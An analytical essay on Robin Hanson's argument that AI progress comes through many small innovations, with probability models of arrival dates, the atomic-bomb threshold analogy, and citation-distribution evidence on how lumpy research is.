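# Many small innovations or rare breakthroughs: what the size of advances implies for when human-level AI arrives

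## The argument that AI will arrive through many small improvements

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly every human task at least as well as a person can. Some forecasters estimate when it will arrive by polling researchers or extrapolating the growth of computing power. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, starts from how technologies have usually advanced. He thinks innovation consists mostly of modest improvements, in AI as in other fields. He has estimated that human-level AI is at least a century away.

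Much of the argument depends on what Hanson calls lumpiness, the degree to which total progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. If progress is very lumpy, a single breakthrough could supply a large share of the progress needed and produce human-level AI with little warning. If it isn't, thousands of improvements each contribute a little, and observers can probably see human-level AI coming. Lumpiness alone doesn't determine the date, since even small advances can come very quickly, or only a few may remain. To get a date, Hanson also needs to say how much progress remains and how fast it is coming.

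### The steps of the argument

The fullest version is in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019. It goes roughly like this, with a note on what each step concerns:

1. Most of the value in innovation comes from many small advances. (Size of advances)
2. AI is an ordinary case of innovation. (Size of advances)
3. So no single discovery is likely to bring human-level AI suddenly. (Size of advances)
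4. Past progress has covered little of the distance, and the current boom looks like earlier ones. (Distance and rate)
5. So human-level AI is far off, at least a century and perhaps several. (Distance and rate)
6. An early surprise is also unlikely. (Both)

Hanson bases the claim about innovation in general on economists' studies of technical change. He adds that a big idea usually needs many small ideas that complement it before it works, so even a breakthrough brings its benefits gradually.

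Hanson's case that AI is ordinary rests partly on its history. He grants that AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at the board game Go, was a lump. But he thinks computing produced comparable lumps throughout the previous 70 years, and people in each earlier boom were just as impressed by the demonstrations of their day. His later essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* adds that progress in one narrow technology often jumps, but jumps in many narrow technologies add up to something smoother, and "mental tasks" is about as broad a category as there is. This seems right so long as the jumps are fairly independent of each other. A single method that improved many tasks at once would make overall progress less smooth, and a large part of the dispute is over whether AI has such methods.

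Small advances don't guarantee a gradual arrival. The wiki page *Lumpiness* describes two ways in which AI might need many small insights. Each insight might make the system a little better, or most might change very little until the collection passes some threshold and ability jumps. Hanson's account of human origins closely resembles the threshold case. He told AI Impacts that human brains differ from chimpanzee brains by modest improvements in things like imitation and motor control, and that these carried humans past a threshold at which culture could accumulate. If he is right, small changes produced one of the most abrupt transitions in the history of life. Inferring from small advances that AI won't arrive suddenly therefore requires assuming that it has no such threshold ahead of it.

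To judge how far away human-level AI is, Hanson trusts people who have worked on AI for a long time, as long as they are asked about their own problems and not about AI in the abstract. His estimate of a century or more comes from an informal survey in which researchers mostly said that twenty years of progress had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human level. In the interview he said he would be very surprised to meet a broadly experienced researcher who thought the field was almost there. Expert support for his estimate has since weakened a great deal. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many experts suddenly began predicting in early 2026 that an intelligence explosion, a rapid burst of AI-driven AI progress, was imminent.

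An early surprise is unlikely on this argument because the average wait is long and progress comes through many small advances. Hanson supposes, for illustration, that the average wait for human-level AI is two centuries. If it depends on a single discovery that could come in any year, the chance of it arriving next year is 1 in 200, which he concedes is high enough to justify doing something. If it depends on a great many small advances instead, he expects the wait to be two centuries give or take about 10%, and next year is hardly worth considering. The size of the advances doesn't change the average, only how far from it the actual date might fall. Someone who assumes small advances but has badly misjudged the average will therefore get a narrow range around the wrong year.

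### From the 2008 debate to the 2019 interview

Hanson developed the argument to oppose a different claim, that one AI could redesign itself so fast that it would go from obscurity to overwhelming power within weeks. He debated this claim in late 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who then shared the blog *Overcoming Bias* with him. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their posts.

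One of Hanson's early examples was Douglas Engelbart, whose team pioneered the computer mouse and hypertext as part of a plan to build tools that would help it build better tools. The team gave a famous demonstration in 1968, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never became radically productive. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have helped. He wrote that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

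Two weeks later, Hanson made a claim about dates almost in passing, while defending Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little, and Hanson found this plausible. But Cyc seemed to hold only a small fraction of human common sense, so he saw "little cause for optimism for human-level AI anytime soon". On this reasoning, if intelligence is mostly accumulated content and the largest collection anyone has built is still tiny, a lot of work remains.

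On 7 December Hanson told Yudkowsky that anyone counting on powerful future insights has to ask how often such insights occur and how many the field would need. Yudkowsky answered that people should first ask whether compact insights exist, and then, as a very different question, whether anyone will find them in a reasonable time. By his own account, then, the existence of big insights doesn't imply an early date for human-level AI. A few days later he listed among his positions that intelligence is mostly architecture (the basic design of a mind, as opposed to what it knows) and that architecture is mostly deep insights. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would together increase it by a factor of about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), which he thought nowhere near enough for the takeover Yudkowsky had in mind. He also saw little sign in AI research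 of such strong insights arriving so close together.

By July 2011, after a live debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson had stated the general premise in its standard form: according to the literature on innovation, "most value comes from many small innovations". He added that innovations of wide scope are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them.

Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that played better without using human knowledge of the game. In March 2018 Hanson replied that one large gain should barely change anyone's estimate of how large gains usually are, just as seismologists learn little about earthquakes in general from a single big one, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He then proposed testing the premise with citation counts, which should be unusually uneven if AI research is unusually lumpy.

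In a 2019 interview with Asya Bergal and Robert Long of AI Impacts, Hanson combined these arguments with an explicit estimate that human-level AI would take a century or several. Bergal (2019) noted afterwards that this is much longer than the 50 years AI researchers gave, and thought the gap explained a lot of Hanson's disagreement with people who work on AI risk.

### Arrival date and takeoff speed

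Takeoff speed is how fast AI improves and changes the world from about the time it reaches human level. The 2008 debate was mainly about takeoff speed, and it is easy to mistake its conclusions for conclusions about when human-level AI will arrive.

Hanson himself separates the question of when AI will arrive from the question of how suddenly it will gain power. His 2017 post *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* defines "foom" as a local explosion in which one initially small AI project becomes more powerful than the rest of the world put together, within hours to months. He writes that someone can believe machines will become much smarter than humans, and even that this will happen soon, without believing in foom. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026) also treats the two questions separately. Alexander makes a separate estimate of the time between artificial general intelligence and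 an AI that could, given its own labs and factories, make a century of technological progress in a year.

Lumpiness bears fairly directly on takeoff, since a team that finds a large lump can leap ahead of everyone else. Its bearing on the arrival date is much looser, and all four combinations of step size and date are coherent:

| | Early arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly small steps | The experts of early 2026, if their forecasts go with the steady progress that 80,000 Hours describes | Hanson, in the interview with AI Impacts |
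| Breakthroughs | Yudkowsky in 2008, as Hanson summarised him in Hanson and Yudkowsky | No clear holder; Hanson's example of one discovery with an average wait of two centuries |

Some entries in the table need qualifying. Hanson's scepticism is about timing, since Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that he predicts artificial life will eventually conquer the earth. Yudkowsky's place in the table depends on Hanson's wording, that someone "soon may come up with" the right architecture, which describes a possibility rather than a forecast. Yudkowsky's own list of positions from that week gives no arrival date.

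The view that AI will arrive early and through small steps matters most here, because anyone who holds it accepts Hanson's premise about innovation but rejects his date. 80,000 Hours says AI has become a bit more useful every month for years, "gradually but relentlessly", and reports in the same article that the experts have moved to very short forecasts. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano may hold this view too. *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* says he doesn't think foom is highly likely but still finds work on AI alignment urgent, although urgency isn't quite the same as an early date.

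One reason to hold this view is the belief that computing power drives progress. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). In the interview, Bergal told Hanson that some people extrapolate the growth of compute, estimate how much a powerful system would need, and get earlier dates than his. Hanson replied that raw computing power isn't enough. He said computers had passed the cockroach in computing power long ago and the mouse more recently, but still no machine could do everything a cockroach does.

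He allowed for an exception. If a general learning algorithm can search for the right system by itself, then human-level AI requires much more computing power than a brain uses, and the wait for that "won't be that long necessarily". He doubted that existing methods were close to being such an algorithm. But in 2011 he had written that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. Together, these concessions leave a good deal of room for an early date. If cheaper hardware supplies most of the progress, human-level AI can come soon even if every insight is small, because the pace depends on how quickly compute grows.

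### The number of innovations and their value

Hanson's argument depends on the claim that most of the value of innovation comes from small innovations. This is much harder to establish than the similar-sounding claim that most innovations are small.

Suppose ten innovations together improve some technology by 100 points, and call an innovation small if it adds fewer than 10 points. Here are two ways the total could break down:

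| | Nine innovations | The tenth | Share of value from small innovations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1 point each | 91 points | 9% |
| Case B | 8 points each | 28 points | 72% |

In both cases, nine out of ten innovations are small. In case A, however, one discovery provided nearly all the value, and anyone who looked at the field before then would have seen very little progress and might have guessed that the goal was centuries away. In case B, the largest innovation still stands out, but the technology would have got 72% of the way without it. Hanson's argument requires most of the value to come from small innovations, as in case B.

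Counting innovations can't distinguish these cases, so the rarity of big discoveries doesn't support Hanson's argument without some measure of how much each innovation contributed. In the interview he said that most papers get few citations, which is a claim about number, but he also made the stronger claim, about value, that the most-cited papers account for a relatively small fraction of all citations.

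He also described the value of tools as following a power law, a pattern with many small values and a few very large ones. How concentrated the value is depends on the law's exponent, α. In the standard form, with α greater than 1, the largest tenth of the items hold a share of the total equal to 0.1 raised to the power (1 − 1/α). That share is 81% when α = 1.1, which resembles case A, and 22% when α = 3, which resembles case B. *Lumpiness* fairly objects that power laws already seem lumpy, and that it is unclear how uneven a distribution has to be to count as lumpy.

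The "size" of an innovation here means its total contribution, which depends on how widely people can use it as well as on how clever it is. Hanson gives the example of pipes in *This AI boom will also bust*. An innovation that makes every kind of pipe cheaper could be worth as much as the world spends on pipes. If most of the value of pipes lies in many small uses, most of the gain will come from those uses, and an innovation that improves only the very largest pipes would contribute less, however ingenious it is.

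Hanson has said he would change his mind if he saw big innovations that made a large difference to the performance of a whole system. As a former AI researcher, he suspected that papers gave too much credit to architecture and too little to the work of making a system function. He suggested that researchers vary the architecture and the effort separately and measure the effect of each. A better architecture that improves performance by 10% is worth using but hardly changes when human-level AI arrives, while one that improves it by a factor of 100 could suddenly put whoever finds it far ahead of everyone else.

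## How the number and size of steps affects the arrival date

A little probability theory makes Hanson's two-century example exact. If we model human-level AI as the end of a series of steps, each of which takes a random length of time, we can vary the number of steps while holding the average total wait fixed and see how the arrival date changes.

### One discovery or many steps

Suppose human-level AI needs a single discovery, which is equally likely to turn up in any year no matter how long people have been looking. The hazard rate, meaning the chance that an event happens in the next year given that it hasn't happened yet, is then constant. The chance of still waiting shrinks by the same proportion every year, so if the average wait is m years, the chance of arrival within t years is

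1 − e^(−t/m)

This formula describes an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation (roughly, how far the actual wait tends to fall from the average) equals its average. If the average wait is 200 years, the chance of arrival is 0.5% next year, the figure Hanson gave AI Impacts, and 22% within 50 years. The wait has an even chance of ending within 139 years and a 10% chance of lasting more than 460. If two centuries pass without the discovery, the chance for the following year is still 0.5%.

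Now suppose human-level AI needs N equal steps, one after another, each with an exponential wait that averages m/N years. The average total is still m. Variances (squared standard deviations) of independent waits add up, so the total has a variance of N × (m/N)² = m²/N, and its standard deviation is

m/√N

The total wait follows a gamma distribution. In t years the field completes x = Nt/m steps on average, and the chance that it gets through all N of them is

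1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(N−1)/(N−1)!)

For four steps and 50 years, x is 1, and the chance comes to 1 − (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6)/e, or 1.9%. For a 200-year average:

| Equal steps | Standard deviation | Arrival next year | Arrival within 50 years | Middle 80% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 0.5% | 22% | 21 to 461 years |
| 4 | 100 years | about 1 in 150 million | 1.9% | 87 to 334 years |
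| 100 | 20 years | almost nil | almost nil | 175 to 226 years |

Hanson's guess that a wait without lumps would take 10% less or 10% more than the average corresponds to about 100 equal steps, since 1/√100 is 10%. But far fewer steps are enough to make a very early arrival unlikely. Four equal steps, which most people would call breakthroughs, cut next year's chance from 1 in 200 to almost nothing, because all four would have to come early. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), a paper Hanson co-wrote about how civilisations arise from dead matter, uses the same reasoning. When each of n steps usually takes much longer than the time available, T, the chance of completing them all grows as Tⁿ. Doubling a short T therefore roughly doubles the chance if one step remains and multiplies it by nearly 16 if four remain.

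With 100 steps, the hazard rate (the chance that human-level AI arrives in the next year if it hasn't already) starts near zero and climbs. After 200 years without human-level AI, it would be about 4%, eight times the chance if only a single discovery were needed.

That figure is for someone who can't see how many steps are complete; seeing them would allow a much more informative forecast. In the interview, Hanson said that a field known to be only halfway to its goal was much less likely to finish in the next five years than a constant yearly chance of 1 in 200 would suggest. Suppose 70 years of work had completed 50 out of 100 equal steps. The other 50 would take about 70 more years, with a standard deviation of about 10. Finishing within five years would require 50 steps in a period that normally yields three or four, whereas the constant chance would give a 2.5% probability of finishing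 by then. Hanson conceded that this reassurance requires some idea of how close the goal is. Without one, the date remains fairly random even if every step is small.

### The same steps with a shorter average

These formulas do not establish that m is 200. If the average wait for human-level AI is 10 years and it requires 100 equal steps, the standard deviation is one year. The middle 80% of outcomes fall between 8.7 and 11.3 years, and human-level AI has a 97% chance of arriving within 12. If it instead requires a single discovery with the same average wait, it has only a 70% chance of arriving within 12 years and a 5% chance of taking more than 30.

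If progress comes in many small steps, human-level AI is less likely to arrive much earlier or much later than expected, whether the expected wait is short or long. Someone who expects it in about a decade because systems keep improving steadily can be more confident of that timing than someone who is waiting for a lucky insight.

### Uncertainty about the rate

In practice nobody knows the average. Suppose a forecaster thinks it could be 20, 60 or 200 years and gives each an equal chance. For each number of steps, the forecaster works out the chance of arrival under all three averages and takes the mean:

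| Arrival within | One step | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 20% | almost nil |
| 25 years | 39% | 33% |
| 50 years | 57% | 35% |
| 100 years | 73% | 67% |

The 25-year row shows the effect most clearly. If the forecaster knew that the average was 60 years, a single discovery would have a 34% chance of arriving within 25 years, and 100 steps would have almost no chance of finishing by then. If the forecaster doesn't know whether the average is 20, 60 or 200 years, that gap shrinks from 34 percentage points to 6. This is because 100 steps will almost certainly finish within 25 years if the average is 20, and almost certainly won't if it is 60 or 200. Nearly all of the 33% chance that 100 steps finish in time therefore comes from the one-third chance that the average is 20.

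The number of steps still matters at some horizons. With 100 steps, arrival takes more than 10 years under all three averages, so the chance of arrival within 10 years stays close to zero unless the forecaster also takes seriously an average of, say, five years. The difference at 50 years arises partly because the forecast uses only three averages, with none between 20 and 60 years.

Small steps alone can't make the forecast narrow. The variance of the arrival date is the sum of the average value of m²/N and the variance of m. More steps shrink the first part but don't change the second. In this example, the standard deviation is 144 years for one step and 78 years for 100 steps, and even an unlimited number of steps would only reduce it to 77. A forecaster who believes in small steps but doesn't know the rate therefore can't justify a range of plus or minus 10%.

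Actual forecasts are at least this wide. Ord (2026), in *broad timelines*, argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to hold a narrow range of dates. He forecasts when AI will be powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong, and will double the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038. The top of that range is about 33 times the bottom. If the average time to arrival were known, a single discovery would give a ratio of about 22, and 100 equal steps would give 1.3. So uncertainty about the rate of progress or the distance remaining must account for some of the width of Ord's range.

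Experience can narrow the uncertainty by ruling out some rates. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, starts from the chance that AI research would have succeeded in its first year, 1956, and revises it downward for each year of failure. One calculation gives equal initial weight to first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. By 2020, the failures have cut the weight on 1/10 to about 7% and raised the weight on 1/1000 to 56%. This change in weights lowers the chance of success by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%. Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how capable AI systems had become, so these numbers illustrate the method and aren't a current forecast.

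This kind of learning is much faster if progress comes in small steps. Suppose the forecaster with the three averages sees 25 years pass without human-level AI. The weight on the 20-year average falls from 33% to 16% if human-level AI takes a single discovery, but to about 0.5% if it takes 100 steps. A prediction based on steady progress is therefore easier to refute, and this applies to optimists' predictions as much as to Hanson's.

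### Steps of unequal size

Real innovations differ in size. In the Pareto distribution, the standard form of a power law, the chance that an item is larger than x is (s/x)^α, where s is the smallest size and α is the exponent.

The share that the largest items supply follows from two facts. The largest fraction p of the items begins at size s × p^(−1/α). And so long as α is above 1, the items above any given size average α/(α − 1) times that size. The largest fraction p therefore contributes p × α/(α − 1) × s × p^(−1/α) per item in the whole collection, while all the items together contribute α/(α − 1) × s. Dividing the first by the second extends the rule for the largest tenth to any fraction p:

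p^(1 − 1/α)

| Exponent | Top 1% | Top 10% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2 | 10% | 32% | 45% |
| α = 1.16 | 53% | 73% | 80% |

The bottom row is the 80/20 rule, where a fifth of the items supply four-fifths of the total. If innovations followed this rule, Hanson's premise that most value comes from small ones would be hard to defend. The smaller 80% of innovations supply more than half of the value only if α exceeds about 1.76. Citations, patents and industrial histories give some idea of the value of α in real research.

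At α = 1 or below, the formula does not work because the distribution has no finite average. Any actual list of innovations has a finite total, but its average tends to rise as the list gets longer. When α is below 1, a few of the largest items dominate the total, however long the list. At α = 0.5, the total of a long list is on average only about twice its largest item. Past progress would then be a poor guide to the future, because one new discovery could outweigh all the earlier ones combined.

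Unequal steps make the arrival date harder to predict because they reduce the effective number of steps. *Multi-stage models for the failure of complex systems, cascading disasters, and the onset of disease* (2018) shows that the total wait for a sequence of steps gets closer to a gamma distribution as the steps' average waits become more alike. When the averages differ, the number of equal steps that would be just as predictable is the square of the total average wait divided by the sum of the squared individual averages. For example, suppose 100 steps take a total of 200 years on average, with one breakthrough accounting for 100 years and the other 99 steps sharing the rest. The total is then about as predictable as it would be with four equal steps, with a standard deviation of about 100 years.

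Four equal steps had a 1.9% chance of finishing within 50 years, but with one breakthrough and 99 small steps the chance is practically zero, because the small steps alone take about a century however early the breakthrough comes. Small steps that have to follow a breakthrough make a surprisingly early arrival unlikely, even when the breakthrough makes the date hard to predict.

Innovations may instead arrive steadily but vary in size, with human-level AI arriving once their sizes add up to a fixed total. If all the innovations were the same size, going from 100 of them to 10,000 would cut the relative spread in the arrival date by a factor of 10. If their sizes followed a power law with α = 1.16, the same increase would only roughly halve the spread. Even 10,000 innovations don't guarantee smooth, predictable progress if their sizes are unequal enough. The inequality is also easy to underestimate,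 because a modest sample will usually miss the rarest and largest innovations.

### When nothing works until the last part is in place

The steps toward a technology don't always bring it visibly closer, and the first atomic bomb is the standard example. According to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015), nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT by 1940, but the best one in 1945 was 4,500 times as potent. The bomb required many separate advances, and its explosive yield was zero until all of them were in place. Insiders could also be badly wrong about what was possible. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a critical chain reaction in uranium was impossible three years before he oversaw the first one, as Yudkowsky recounts in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*.

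To see what this does to the arrival date, suppose human-level AI needs ten parts and people work on all of them at once. Each part has an exponential wait averaging 20 years, independent of the others, and the system does nothing until it has all ten. While ten parts are missing, the wait for the next one averages 20/10 = 2 years. With nine missing it averages 20/9, and so on down to the last part, which takes another 20 years on average. The expected total is

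20 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 59 years

The chance of having all ten parts within 20 years is 1%, even though on average more than six will be ready by then. The standard deviation is about 25 years, so the date is about as predictable as it would be with five or six equal steps in a row. Adding parts lengthens the wait less than proportionally. With 100 parts, it averages 104 years.

Someone who looks only at what the system can do sees no progress for 59 years and then all of it at once, even though most of the parts arrive in the first half of that period and the rest of the time is spent waiting for the last few. The objection is therefore a good reason not to infer a distant date from poor performance, and not to expect plenty of warning. But it doesn't show that the date is early. If anything, needing every part makes the date later than the average wait for any one of them.

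Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used the need for many parts to argue for a late date. They forecast AI that could do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, and calculated its chance of arriving by 2043 as the joint probability of a number of necessary steps. Arguments of this kind can go wrong by treating the steps as independent. Ten independent steps with a 60% chance each have a joint chance of 0.6%. But suppose AI progress is equally likely to be generally fast, giving each step a 95% chance, or generally slow, giving each a 25% chance. Each step still has a 60% chance overall, but the joint chance is now 30%. Multiplying the probabilities correctly requires the chance of each step *given that the earlier ones succeeded*, and those conditional chances are hard to estimate well.

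Davidson applied the all-parts-needed model to artificial general intelligence, which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He varied the number of parts while keeping the chance of success in the first 100 years of research the same, and his forecast changed surprisingly little. In his central case, the chance of success by 2036 was 4.2% with one part, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100. More parts made success much less likely in the first few decades after 1956 and more likely in later years, which had begun by 2020. A version with ten steps in sequence had a stronger effect of the same kind, and its annual chance of success overtook the one-part model's after about 50 years.

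Davidson's result depends on not knowing how many parts are missing. Under his model, there could be only one left. Showing that several independent parts were still far from complete would lower the near-term chance, while showing that just one was left would raise it. His result also depends on holding the 100-year chance fixed. Someone who thinks that needing 100 parts makes AI much harder should lower that chance too, which will also lower the forecast for 2036.

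The toy model leaves out two things that sped up the development of the atomic bomb. One is alternative routes. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, the project pursued three ways of enriching uranium in parallel and also produced plutonium. If each of the ten parts had two independent routes and needed only one to succeed, the expected wait would fall from 59 years to 29.

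The other is a change in effort. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* says that physicists generally didn't think nuclear weapons were possible until a few years before they were used, and that once people took the possibility seriously, they thought it deserved a significant fraction of GDP. Suppose that people invest heavily once seven of the ten parts are ready, and that this makes the last three come ten times faster. The expected total falls to about 26 years. This weakens any forecast that assumes a constant rate, including one based on small steps, because the rate may jump when the goal looks close.

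How much AI resembles the bomb is a separate question. Hanson's point that big ideas need small complements suggests a smoother path, but only if each complement makes the big idea work slightly better as it arrives. He was discussing innovation in general, not responding to the bomb example, where the big idea didn't work at all until every complement was ready.

AI probably falls somewhere in between, since people can often supply the missing parts themselves. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of drivers who already use computers to navigate, so navigation won't suddenly improve when self-driving cars arrive. Partial progress is therefore useful and visible. AI Impacts acknowledges that this doesn't work for every ability. If a computer reacts quickly but can't drive safely, a human driver can't use its speed.

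The bomb may also be an unusual case physically. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a blog post, points out that nuclear reactions have a far higher energy density than chemical ones, with nothing in between for a half-successful weapon to use. It adds that almost the only way a nuclear weapon can be worse is by costing more. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the bomb jumped about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in explosive power per kilogram. But early bombs cost around $16,800 to make for each ton of TNT they replaced, or about $111,000 including development, while the TNT cost roughly $10,500. Explosive power per dollar therefore did not leap in 1945. So whether human-level AI arrives abruptly will depend partly on what people measure, and a very expensive first system could exist some years before it changes much.

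Fission is also the source of a different threshold argument. If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* observes that a chain reaction fizzles out when each neutron produces less than one new neutron on average, even though that average can rise smoothly. If the average is 0.9, a single neutron leads to 10 in total, counting itself. At 0.99 it leads to 100, and at 1 or above there is no limit. The change is abrupt, but anyone who can measure the average and how fast it is rising can predict when it will reach 1. With AI, people can measure trends in what systems do, such as the length of the tasks they complete, without knowing what value corresponds to the threshold, or whether there is one.

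## What citation counts show about the size of research advances

Nobody records how much each piece of research has contributed to AI, so Hanson's proposed test uses citations as a stand-in. In his March 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, he reasoned that bigger advances collect more citations, so if AI research is unusually lumpy, a few papers should hold an unusually large share of its citations. He thought the data would show this even if only machine learning was lumpy, and only in the previous five years. He expected the lumpiness of its citations to be "not much bigger than in most research fields through history".

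This prediction compares fields, so it differs from Hanson's premise that most value comes from small innovations. If every field got most of its progress from a handful of papers, machine learning could be typical and the premise would still be false. Testing both claims therefore requires knowing how uneven citations are in general and whether AI is unusual.

### One curve for most fields

Hanson took his evidence from *Science of science*, a 2018 review by Fortunato, Bergstrom and colleagues in the journal *Science*. Raw citation counts are hard to compare across fields because citations are much more common in some than in others. According to the review, a mathematics paper with 100 citations has had more impact in its field than a microbiology paper with 300. But dividing each paper's count by the average for its field and year gives nearly the same distribution in every discipline.

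The underlying study, *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008), used articles and letters in 14 fields from the Web of Science database. The papers were mostly from 1999, with additional sets from 1990 and 2004 for three of the fields. In 1999 the average ranged from about 6 citations per paper in aerospace engineering to 39 in developmental biology. When each paper's citation count was divided by the average for its field and year, all the fields fell close to one lognormal curve, meaning that the logarithms of these relative counts follow a bell curve.

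The average relative count is 1 by construction, so the only parameter to fit was σ², the variance of the logarithm. The fitted values ranged from 1.0 to 1.8, and a single curve for all the fields had σ² = 1.3.

That number is enough to work out how much the top papers hold. In a lognormal distribution, the largest fraction p of the items has a share of the total equal to

Φ(σ − z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the top fraction p of a bell curve begins. With σ² = 1.3, σ is 1.14. The top 10% begins at z = 1.28, so its share is Φ(−0.14), or 44%. For the top 1%, z is 2.33 and the share is Φ(−1.19), or 12%.

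| Most cited papers | Share if σ² = 1.0 | Share if σ² = 1.3 | Share if σ² = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
| Top 10% | 39% | 44% | 52% |
| Top 20% | 56% | 62% | 69% |
| Top 50% | 84% | 87% | 91% |

Direct counts agree well with the middle column. *Skewness of citation impact data and covariates of citation distributions* (2016) quotes a 2011 analysis by Albarrán and colleagues in which 9 to 10% of articles received about 44% of all citations. It also quotes Per Seglen's 1992 finding that the most cited half of articles received nearly 90% of citations.

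Hanson told AI Impacts that the most cited papers hold a relatively small fraction of all citations. Whether he was right depends on how many papers he meant. The top 1% holds 12% of citations, which is a small fraction of the total, though 12 times an equal share. The top 13% holds half, and it would be odd to call that a small fraction. His premise holds up if "small" advances are all the papers outside the top 10%, which have 56% of citations, but not if they are only the bottom 80%, which have 38%.

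His claim about single breakthroughs is better supported, because no paper in these data received anywhere near most of a year's citations in its field. Multiplying the number of papers in each of Radicchi and colleagues' samples by the average citation count gives a rough total for that sample. In the 1999 samples, the most cited paper in each field received between 0.4% and 2.3% of the total. The highest share in any sample was 4.6%, for neuroimaging in 1990.

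### Fields that don't fit

Later tests found that the common curve is a good approximation with a fair number of exceptions. Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, examined about 750,000 papers from 1999 in 184 fields. They calculated what share of each field's papers had a relative count high enough to be in the top 10% overall. In 55 fields the share was below 9% or above 11%, compared with about 13 fields expected by chance if every field followed the same curve. Crystallography had the lowest share, at 7%, and the materials science of paper and wood had the highest, at 14%.

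Uncited papers account for much of the disagreement. Radicchi and colleagues had left them out, and when Waltman and colleagues did the same, only 23 of 176 fields fell outside the range, compared with about 14 expected by chance. The remaining deviations don't look like pure chance, because the fields that were unusually uneven in 1999 tended to be so in 1994 too. Waltman and colleagues suggest that the impact of papers may vary more in some fields than in others. That would help Hanson's method, which depends on citations reflecting real differences in lumpiness.

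They also found that fields differed much more when citations were counted over three years instead of ten. A test of recent machine learning papers would therefore need to compare them with equally recent papers from other fields.

Older papers cause problems too. In *Universality of citation distributions: A new understanding* (2021), Golosovsky followed 40,195 physics papers published in 1984. Their relative citation curves matched each year for the first eight years, but later curves diverged. Still, citation distributions in most fields and journals are fairly close to lognormal. Stringer, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Statistical validation of a global model* (2010), could reject a lognormal for only 30 of 2,184 journals, and Golosovsky's survey of later work puts σ at 1 to 1.2, a variance of 1.0 to 1.4.

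### Computer science and machine learning

Nobody seems to have run Hanson's exact test, which is to divide the citations of machine learning papers from one year by their average and compare the curve with those of other fields over the same number of years. The only computing field in Radicchi and colleagues' sample was cybernetics, with 704 papers, and it fitted the common curve. But their fields are groups of journals, and a lot of computer science appears at conferences.

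Franceschet (2009), in *The skewness of computer science*, collected citations up to August 2009 for 9,140 journal articles and 9,013 conference papers from 1999. The most cited 7% of journal articles received more than half of the citations to journal articles, and the most cited 3% of conference papers received more than half of the citations to conference papers. On the common curve, it would take 13% of papers to reach half. One conference paper had 2,707 citations, about 7% of the conference total.

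Neither the journal papers nor the conference papers fitted a lognormal well. The most cited 3 to 4% followed a power law, with α of about 1.8 for journals and 1.4 for conferences. (Here α describes the chance that a paper exceeds a given citation count. Franceschet's published exponents, 2.80 and 2.38, are one higher because they describe the density of papers at a given count.) With α at 1.4, a lognormal fitted to the bulk of the papers will understate the share of citations that goes to the very top ones.

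Two recent studies cover fields closer to machine learning. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) analyses 60,406 papers from seven leading conferences on AI and language processing between 2014 and 2024. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses 7.2 million computer science papers. Both report the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and approaches 1 if a single paper has them all. The common curve has a Gini of 0.58. For comparison, *Universality of Citation Distributions for Academic Institutions and Journals* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and Chakrabarti, 2016) gives average Ginis for papers from single institutions and single journals in other research.

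| Papers | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Common curve of Radicchi and colleagues | 0.58 |
| Single journals, Chatterjee and colleagues | about 0.58 |
| Single institutions, Chatterjee and colleagues | about 0.66 |
| Computer science journals, 1999, Franceschet | 0.73 (0.66 without uncited papers) |
| Computer science conferences, 1999, Franceschet | 0.88 (0.73 without uncited papers) |
| Seven AI conferences, 2014–2024, Ma and colleagues | 0.6 to 0.8 |
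| All computer science, Lu and colleagues | 0.60, rising to 0.69 after 2017 |

The figures that exclude uncited papers follow from Franceschet's data. He found that 21% of journal articles and 56% of conference papers had no citations. If a fraction u of papers is uncited, the overall Gini is u + (1 − u)G, where G is the Gini of the cited papers.

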